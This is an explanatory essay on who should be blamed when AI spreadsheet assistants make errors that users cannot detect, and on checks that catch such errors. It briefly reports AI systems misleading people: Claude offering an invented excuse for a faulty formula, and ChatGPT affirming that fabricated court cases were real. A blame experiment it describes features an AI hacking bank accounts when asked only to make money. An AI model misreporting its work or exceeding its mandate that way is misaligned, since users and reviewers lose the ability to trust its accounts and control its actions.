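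People don't always blame the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses. The technicians couldn't have known, and the press blamed the computer. Elish thinks this was partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. An office seldom spends months investigating a bad budget, so Grace can't count on anyone finding out that she did her best.

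The comparison fits Grace well because she had formal control but couldn't use it. She couldn't see that the pension contributions were missing, just as the operators couldn't see the water level. The comparison fits Owen badly because he had real control and ignored a warning he could have acted on.

Office users also have options that a pilot doesn't. The crew of Flight 447 had a few minutes and couldn't leave the plane. Grace had days, and she could have made a simpler budget by hand or asked someone to review this one. An employee like Leila has fewer of these options, so her situation is closer to the pilots'. Elish also writes about public blame rather than legal liability. An employee who is blamed for an assistant's error is unlikely to have to pay for the loss as well.

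### The case for holding users responsible

The best reason to hold users responsible is that they chose to delegate the work. If Grace had asked a friend to do the budget and handed it in unchecked, the trustees could reasonably have complained to her. But this makes her answerable for choosing to use an assistant, which may have been sensible. It doesn't show that she should have found the error. Her choice also depended on what she had been told, and Microsoft tells people they don't need to be Excel experts to use Copilot.

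Users also benefit. Grace got a budget in minutes that might have taken her two days, and it seems fair that someone who enjoys the savings should accept some of the risk. But the charity also got a cheaper budget, and the vendor got a subscription fee. If benefit creates responsibility, all three should share it, and an employee on a fixed salary may benefit least.

The user also usually knows better than the vendor what the result is for, so it is reasonable to expect Grace to take care and to check facts about her own organisation. But that knowledge doesn't help her check the formula.

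Finally, the user may be the last person who can stop an error before it does harm. That matters a lot if they can recognise the error, as Owen could have. If they can't, it only means that nobody else will catch it.

All four arguments are stronger if the vendor has warned the user to check. But a warning doesn't make the user able to check. If a pharmacist told patients to confirm that their tablets contained the right chemical, a patient who took the wrong drug wouldn't be at fault for failing to analyse it. It would be fair, though, to expect the patient to read the name on the box. Similarly, it's fair to expect Grace to confirm that the budget includes every employee, because she knows who works there.

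A vendor could reply that people who can't check a result shouldn't rely on it. That is reasonable advice for a decision worth £30,000, and a user who understood it and carried on regardless would deserve some blame. But a general warning doesn't help users recognise that they can't check a result, because they may think, as Grace did, that they already have.

### Who can prevent the error most cheaply?

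Another approach gives the duty to whoever can prevent the error at the lowest cost, rather than asking who deserves blame. The idea comes from the economic analysis of accidents. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) trace it to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who proposed that accident law should, apart from doing justice, minimise the total cost of accidents, prevention, administration and insurance. Calabresi and Hirschoff argued for making the "cheapest cost avoider" liable, meaning the party best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it and to act on that comparison.

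Suppose 10,000 people each make a budget with the same assistant and spend $20 worth of time checking their budget, for a total of $200,000. The vendor could instead build a safeguard for $50,000. If both methods stopped the same errors, the vendor should build the safeguard, even if it raised its price by $5 a user to cover the cost. But if the product had fewer than 2,500 users, checking would cost less than the safeguard.

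In practice, the two methods won't stop the same errors. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 budgets contain an error that would cost $5,000, for a total loss of $500,000 if none were stopped. Only the user could recognise 40 of these errors, because they involve local facts such as which tab has this year's pay rates. The safeguard stops 50 of the other 60.

| Who acts | Cost of prevention | Errors stopped | Loss from remaining errors | Total cost |
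| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | $0 | 0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Users who find 20% of errors | $200,000 | 20 | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| Users who find 60% of errors | $200,000 | 60 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| The vendor | $50,000 | 50 | $250,000 | $300,000 |
| The vendor, and users who check only local facts | $100,000 | 82 | $90,000 | $190,000 |

Checking by users is worthwhile only if they find more than 40% of errors. The safeguard breaks even if it stops 10%, but it would have to stop more than 30% to do better than users who find 60%.

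The last row assumes that users spend $5 each checking only the facts they know about, and find 32 of the 40 local errors. This arrangement is by far the cheapest, because each party looks for the errors it is good at finding. The figures are invented, and a safeguard that stopped few errors would change the ranking. But no safeguard can detect an error that depends on something only the user knows, so the vendor can't take over the whole duty.

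Researchers who study AI accidents tend to favour putting more of the duty on developers. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites several economic analyses that found developers could prevent harm at the lowest cost in most cases, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) describes a growing consensus on this, with a range of caveats. Both works are mainly about catastrophes, which an ordinary user can do much less to prevent than the nurse who knows which tab payroll uses can do to prevent a spreadsheet error.

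Making somebody liable also changes how they behave. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this. An AI company decides how much to invest in accuracy, which its customers can't observe. A professional then decides whether to use the AI and whether to make the effort to verify its answer. A mistake may harm a client. In the model, if the professional is liable, they have the right incentive to verify, but the company has little reason to improve its product. If the company is liable, it invests more and the professional verifies less.

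De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the user liable is worthwhile only if it leads the user to check and if checking matters enough. Their model is about experts such as doctors and lawyers. The case for user liability should be even weaker for a user like Grace, whose checks can't reveal the error. They also find that once the technology is accurate enough, checking becomes unnecessary and the company should be liable. Before that point, better technology can do harm, because people may stop checking while checking is still worthwhile.

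Asking who could prevent an error most cheaply is a good way to assign the duty to check, and perhaps liability, but it doesn't establish who deserves blame. A vendor might be able to prevent an error most cheaply even if it had no reason to expect it. Calabresi explicitly treats justice as a separate requirement.

### How observers divide the blame

Experiments show how people assign blame, which may differ from how they should. *The Bot Made Me Do It* (Magni and Tang, 2026) reports the experiment closest to spreadsheet work. In it, 341 business students in Singapore were asked to imagine that a colleague called Alex had sent them a spreadsheet for a presentation. Some read that ChatGPT had helped Alex with the calculations, and others that a friend had. On a seven-point scale, the students held Alex more responsible when ChatGPT had helped (5.20) than when a friend had (4.87).

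This small difference may be reasonable, because a friend who does the sums can share responsibility for them and ChatGPT can't. The faulty spreadsheets also had misspelled months and unrealistic values, so Alex was more like Owen than Grace. The experiment doesn't show how people would judge a colleague who couldn't have seen the error.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found a similar effect in four experiments with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake with loans, where it was unclear which member had caused it. They gave the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, even when they imagined being that human. Nyilasy and colleagues think people see an AI as having less freedom to choose, so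 they hold the human who could have overruled it more responsible. Because nothing in the story showed that the human was at fault, this is fairly direct evidence that people create moral crumple zones.

People hold a person less responsible when that person has less to do. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, gave 300 adults one of three versions of a story about a bad legal decision. When the AI only organised documents, participants rated the human reviewer's responsibility at 5.56 out of 7. When the AI did most of the analysis and the reviewer mainly looked for procedural errors, the reviewer's rating fell to 3.87 and the AI's rating rose from 1.99 to 4.76. The versions differed in several ways, so it isn't clear from the experiment whether participants cared more about the AI's role or the reviewer's lack of control.

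It also matters who chose the method. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), participants judged a case in which an AI stole money by hacking bank accounts. They blamed the user more than the AI (87 points to 47) when the user had ordered the hacking, but blamed the AI more (74 to 50) when the user had only asked it to make money. Most spreadsheet users are in the second position, since they ask for a budget and the assistant chooses the formulas. The comparison is limited, though, because theft is much more shocking than a wrong formula, and a user who hands in a budget has also presented it as their own work.

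In the interviews and comments collected for *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), experienced AI users often blamed the person in a story for poor prompting, while others blamed the developer. A manager who is good with AI may therefore judge a non-expert more harshly.

Blaming the AI doesn't necessarily protect the user, because somebody else eventually has to take the AI's share of the fault. For *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide the fault for an accident between the victim, the user, the company behind the AI and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI can't legally be at fault, and asked them to divide it again.

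When jurors could no longer blame the AI, at least some of its share went to the user or the victim rather than the company in 73% of the answers that had blamed it. Part of this is expected, because scaling up the remaining three shares proportionally increases all of them. But in 27% of the answers, the user or victim received more than this scaling would explain. One participant, judging a case about a leaked manuscript, first assigned 15% of the fault to the AI, 40% to the company and 35% to the user. Without the AI, the participant assigned 30% to the company and 45% to the user.

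## What would stop errors from depending on a user who cannot see them?

It would be better to show users an error in a form they can recognise, or to give the checking to someone who already can. Deciding who should take the blame for a wrong budget doesn't prevent the next one. Thorne and Collins observe that many organisations have effectively spent decades telling people to be more careful, and that it hasn't worked. It wouldn't have helped Grace, who spent two hours checking and still couldn't read the formula.

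### Showing what a formula does to each row

Software can sometimes reveal a mistake to a person who can't read the formula. *Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "co-audit tool" for software that helps people check AI output. One of its examples is COLDECO, an experimental Excel add-in.

Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *COLDECO*, illustrate it with a table of 11 people. The user asks for a column of initials, and the AI writes code that joins the first letters of each person's first, middle and last names. The top rows look right, but two people have no middle name, and the code leaves their initials blank. COLDECO gives the user three kinds of help:

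- A plain-language description lists the letters that the code joins. It sounds sensible, so it doesn't reveal the mistake.
- Summary rows show one example from each group of rows that the code treats alike. Here there are two groups, nine people with initials and two without, so the user sees a blank straight away.
- Helper columns split the calculation into parts and show the result of each part. The column that joins the first two letters is blank for the same two people, which shows where the code fails.

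This could have helped Grace. COLDECO groups rows partly by whether their values are blank or positive, so the employees with zero pension contributions should have appeared as a separate group. She could have noticed the error without reading the formula. It would have helped the nurse less, because a colleague's pay rate is positive, just like the correct one. Summary rows also can't show a record that isn't in the table.

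The evidence that COLDECO works is weak. Ferdowsi and colleagues asked 24 people to judge whether four AI-written calculations were correct, with seven minutes for each. On the two correct ones, people gave the right verdict 43 times out of 48. On the two faulty ones, which were also more complicated, they gave the right verdict 20 times out of 48, gave the wrong one 12 times and ran out of time 16 times.

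Helper columns didn't significantly improve the results. On one faulty calculation, 2 of the 12 people with helper columns judged it correctly, compared with 7 of the 12 without them. That gap could be due to chance, but people had to split the calculation four times to reach the bug, which may have overwhelmed them. Everyone had at least the descriptions and summary rows, so the experiment can't show whether using COLDECO is better than not using it. Three quarters of the participants were also at least moderately experienced programmers.

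Participants liked the helper columns anyway, and one called them a "show-your-work button", but this doesn't show that the columns helped them find errors. Laying out the steps of an analysis also had mixed effects in Virk and Liu's study.

Plain-language descriptions are more useful when they state an assumption the user can judge. Gordon and colleagues describe a tool that translates code back into numbered steps. In their example, the steps for a request to calculate average monthly sales include "Column sales divided by 12". Anyone who knows the column already holds monthly figures can see that this is wrong. COLDECO generates its descriptions from the code using templates, so they can't include an invented excuse like the one Claude gave Grossman and Hsu.

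Checking tools can also make people less careful. When Sabouri and colleagues tested their agent that paused at each step, participants and the tool found an average of 2.12 problems per session, compared with 1.75 with the ordinary agent. But the finished work was no better, and one participant said they trusted the pausing agent more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Gordon and colleagues warn about this risk because a co-audit tool doesn't guarantee that a result is correct.

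### Writing down the right answers first

Some professional programmers write tests before code. Each test gives an input and the result the code should produce. *Leveraging Test Driven Development with Large Language Models* (Thorne and Sarkar, 2025) proposes writing tests first for AI-written code and formulas too.

Take the participant in the study by Liang and colleagues who wanted a sheet to display "Excellent" only for a grade of 100%. The assistant's formula displayed it when a row of scores added up to exactly 100. If the grade had three parts, each marked out of 100, the participant could have written two tests beforehand:

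- Scores of 100, 100 and 100 should produce "Excellent". The formula would have displayed 300.
- Scores of 100, 0 and 0 should not. The formula would have displayed "Excellent".

Both tests fail, so the participant would have known the formula was wrong even without understanding it. Software could also rerun the tests whenever the formula changed.

Tests catch errors only in the cases somebody thinks to test. If Grace had tested the pension formula on someone employed for ten years, it would have passed, because it failed only for people hired since April. An assistant could suggest unusual cases, such as a new starter or a blank cell, but Grace should work out the right answers herself, because the assistant might make the same mistake in the test as in the formula.

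Thorne and Sarkar have no results yet. They cite earlier research in which language models did better on programming benchmarks when given tests, which is encouraging but didn't involve non-experts writing the tests. They plan an experiment with 40 to 50 computing students writing Python, so even a good result would be weak evidence about office workers. Although writing tests adds to users' work, they are able to do it.

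### Making the assistant search, ask and admit doubt

Improving a formula won't help if the assistant hasn't read the right tab. Garre and colleagues examined four failed answers, and in each case the missing evidence was in the file. They suggest that a model should list every tab and embedded object before it answers, compare its answer with each condition in the request, and scan for every entry that fits.

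For the rent table, the list would have included the BreakClauses tab, and the comparison would have shown that no tenancy in the answer qualified through a break alone. This is one of the few measures aimed directly at omissions, and the vendor could build it in without adding work for the user. But Garre and colleagues haven't tested it. The models could already have listed the tabs with a few lines of code, so any improvement would have to come from requiring them to do it.

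Listing the tabs also doesn't ensure that the model reads them properly. In 21 of the 70 requests, the answer depends on layout or on features such as colours, crossed-out text and comments. A common way of loading a workbook into code keeps the values but drops those features.

A user could also ask for the list, marked to show which tabs the assistant used. If "Rates 2" were marked "not used", the nurse would know what to do. The list would usually be short, since the median workbook in the test has four worksheets, although one workbook has 60.

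Some missing facts aren't in the workbook, so the assistant has to ask for them. Kumar and colleagues tested a version of Copilot with a plan mode, which asked questions before it changed anything, and participants answered 88 of the 99 questions. Asking Maya when the new customers would pay could have prevented her error, if she had passed the question on to Tom.

Plans are less useful than questions for a non-expert. Only 10 of the 24 participants changed the first plan they saw, and Kumar and colleagues had told the model to leave technical details out of that plan. A user could approve a sensible plan and still get a bad formula. Plan mode also took longer, 10.4 minutes on average against 8.8, and produced workbooks with similar features. The researchers compared those features but did not count errors, so it is unclear whether plan mode made the workbooks more accurate.

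An assistant can also mark the parts of an answer most likely to be wrong, so that people know where to start checking. Gordon and colleagues cite an experiment with an AI search tool that coloured numbers according to the model's confidence, which helped people spot incorrect information faster. But a tool can't colour a row the assistant left out, and a model may be confident about a column it has misread.

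### Comparing the result with an independent total

Reconciliation means comparing a figure in the workbook with the same figure from another source. It requires no knowledge of formulas, and it can catch omissions if the other source is complete.

Suppose Ruth, who priced the café refit, has four written estimates from the people who will do the work. Before sending the quote, she adds them up on a calculator and compares the result with the labour total in the workbook.

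| Trade | Written estimate | Amount the formula counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joiners | £14,000 | £14,000 |
| Decorators | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Electricians | £22,000 | £0 |
| Plumbers | £18,000 | £0 |
| Total | £64,000 | £24,000 |

The workbook shows only its total, £24,000, but from that Ruth can see that £40,000 is missing, even if she doesn't know why.

Suppose the formula counts all four trades, but the electricians based their estimate on an old floor plan and will charge £27,000. The calculator and the workbook both give £64,000, so the check passes, and the quote is £5,000 too low. Ruth's check can find mistakes in the addition but not in the estimates, because both totals use the same estimates.

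A matching total can also hide a timing error. Maya could have compared the sales in her forecast with the customers' orders and found that they agreed to the pound, but the money would still have arrived two months late.

Thorne and Collins recommend reconciliation and other simple checks, such as whether the number of rows is plausible and whether signs, dates and units make sense. In one of their cases, the cryptocurrency company Crypto.com paid out A$10.5 million by mistake and didn't notice for seven months, because no check compared the payment with the intended refund. In 2026, Sutter County in California received about $105 million in education money instead of $25 million because one row in a spreadsheet had shifted. The county noticed the windfall and returned it.

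These cases show that a basic comparison can catch very large errors, though not how often it would catch ordinary ones.

The assistant can build some checks into the workbook. Stirk found that asking Claude to add a balance check to the balance sheet improved the result, but that a person still had to review the result. A balance sheet can balance even when the sales figure in it is wrong. Ruth's calculator is a better check in one way, because the assistant had nothing to do with it.

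### Reviewers, owners and logs

Employers can't have an expert examine every workbook, so they need a rule for choosing which ones to check. Thorne and Collins recommend matching the scrutiny to the importance of the decision rather than the size of the spreadsheet. At the 2024 UK general election, a spreadsheet fault led officials in Putney to announce a total that left out 6,558 votes. An error in a design spreadsheet for a children's hospital in Edinburgh went unnoticed for eight years, and the ventilation needed £16 million of remedial work.

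An office might let people use their own plans after a quick reconciliation, but require a qualified reviewer for anything that commits the organisation to a large payment, goes to a bank or affects someone's pay. Under this rule, Grace would have sent her budget to an accountant, because the charity was going to hire someone based on it.

The accountant would do the checking that Grace can't. They would still miss some errors, and they would have to open the workbook, which Tom never did. The employer would also have to give the reviewer time, or the rule would only move Grace's problem to someone more senior.

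Important workbooks should also have a named owner, who knows what the workbook is for and controls changes to it. The Hobart Cup was too short because the staff who knew how to correct its spreadsheet had left. An owner could have written the correction down.

An assistant can help with this. Stirk had Claude write a worksheet explaining a workbook's structure, assumptions and limitations, and found it a clear starting point. But he warns that such explanations may include plausible but false statements, so the owner has to check the explanations too.

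Naming an owner can do harm if the employer picks the wrong person. If the charity made Grace the owner of a budget she couldn't read, its policy would make her a moral crumple zone. An owner needs either the knowledge to judge the workbook or the authority to delay a decision until someone else has judged it.

Some workbooks are important enough to replace with purpose-built systems. The Williams Formula One team ran its car-building process from an Excel file with 20,000 cells until it made that change in 2025. A small charity won't do that for a budget, but it could pay an accountant once to build and test a template. Grace would then enter salaries each year instead of asking an assistant for new formulas.

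A log of what the assistant changed can protect a user from unfair blame, but it doesn't catch errors by itself. A reviewer can use it to find the formulas that the AI wrote. If the employer expects a non-expert to read the log before using the result, that person has another document they can't judge.

### A second AI as the checker

A user can ask a second AI to check the workbook, which takes minutes and doesn't need an accountant, but it may miss the same errors as the first. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that some UK business leaders already do this. It describes a survey by the research company GWI in which 56% of respondents had made a major decision using an AI insight that later turned out to be wrong or misleading, which may explain why they want a second check.

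Suppose a set of workbooks contains 100 errors, and each of two AI checkers would find 60 of them alone. If they miss errors independently, the second finds 60% of the 40 that the first missed, which is 24.

But suppose neither AI can find 20 of the errors, perhaps because those errors depend on facts that aren't in the files. Each finds 75% of the other 80, so each still finds 60. The second AI finds 75% of the 20 detectable errors that the first misses, or 15. At worst, both find the same 60.

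| | Independent checkers | Some shared blind spots | Identical blind spots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First AI finds | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Second AI adds | 24 | 15 | 0 |
| Errors left | 16 | 25 | 40 |

In general, if neither checker can find a share *s* of the errors, and each independently finds a share *q* of the rest, the share that both miss is:

*s* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *q*)²

Adding more checkers of the same kind can reduce only the second part. In the middle column, a third AI would find about four of the remaining 25 errors. A person who knew the business and could recognise half of the 20 hidden errors would find ten, even if they were very bad at formulas.

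There is some evidence that AI checkers share blind spots. When Thorne tested 20 models on planted errors in 2025, many of them overlooked the same kinds of mistake, including wrong numbers that should have been obvious. Copilot found 4 of the 12 errors. Current models would probably do better, but models from different companies may still miss the same kinds of mistake.

The most impressive results come from *MBABench*, in which an AI judge graded finance workbooks. The judge agreed with human experts on 92% of 408 expert judgements. When the researchers planted errors in the calculations and formulas of correct workbooks, the judge caught 31 of 33. It also flagged a formula that added up the wrong quarters but happened to give the right answer.

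However, the judge had a correct solution and a detailed list of criteria to check each workbook against. Five specialists spent more than 700 hours writing the criteria, planting errors and grading examples. An office checking a new forecast has no correct solution to compare it with, so it shouldn't expect 92%.

Even at that score, the user would have to check the judge's verdicts. The judge applied 17 criteria to each workbook, so an 8% error rate means about 1.4 wrong verdicts per workbook. Some would be missed errors and others false alarms. An accountant can dismiss a false alarm quickly, but Grace can't read the formula, so she couldn't tell which of the two AIs was right.

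Gordon and colleagues advise against relying on a language model to check itself. They cite the lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had invented were real. It said they were, and a judge later fined him.

A second AI is more useful when it has different information. If Tom gave one the new customers' contracts and asked it to compare their payment terms with Maya's forecast, it could find an error that rereading the forecast would not reveal. This is a form of reconciliation in which the AI does the tedious part. Tom could then check any difference against the contract himself.

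### Does checking cancel out the time saved?

One objection to these measures is that people use an assistant to save time. A user who has to write tests, answer questions, reconcile totals and wait for a reviewer might as well have built the spreadsheet by hand. Liang and colleagues cite earlier research in which spreadsheet tools could make work more accurate but slower.

Suppose a junior who costs £20 an hour needs four hours to build a forecast, and a senior colleague who costs £60 an hour reviews it in one. With an AI assistant, the junior needs only ten minutes, but the senior may need three hours to review the forecast thoroughly because nobody can explain the formulas.

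| | Junior's time | Senior's time | Total time | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Built by hand, ordinary review | 4 hours | 1 hour | 5 hours | £140 |
| Built by AI, ordinary review | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour 10 minutes | £63 |
| Built by AI, thorough review | 10 minutes | 3 hours | 3 hours 10 minutes | £183 |

Even with thorough review, using the assistant saves almost two hours compared with building the forecast by hand, but it costs £43 more because the senior does nearly all the work. The objection is therefore partly right, since an employer that insisted on thorough review of everything could lose money by using an assistant.

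If 2% of forecasts contain a serious error, and thorough review raises the chance of finding it from 20% to 60%, the extra two hours are worth £120 only when the error would cost more than £15,000 (£120 ÷ (0.02 × 0.4)). Helen's letter to the bank might justify the extra time, but a forecast of the stationery budget wouldn't.

Gordon and colleagues suggest judging a co-audit tool by whether it is worth the time people spend on it each week. Helper columns might be worth it for an accountant who reviews formulas all day, but not for someone who needs four clicks to find a bug.

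Reconciliation is much cheaper, at £1.67 for five minutes of the junior's time. Even if it caught only one in five serious errors, it would pay for itself whenever such an error would cost more than about £420, and Ruth's missing labour was worth £40,000.
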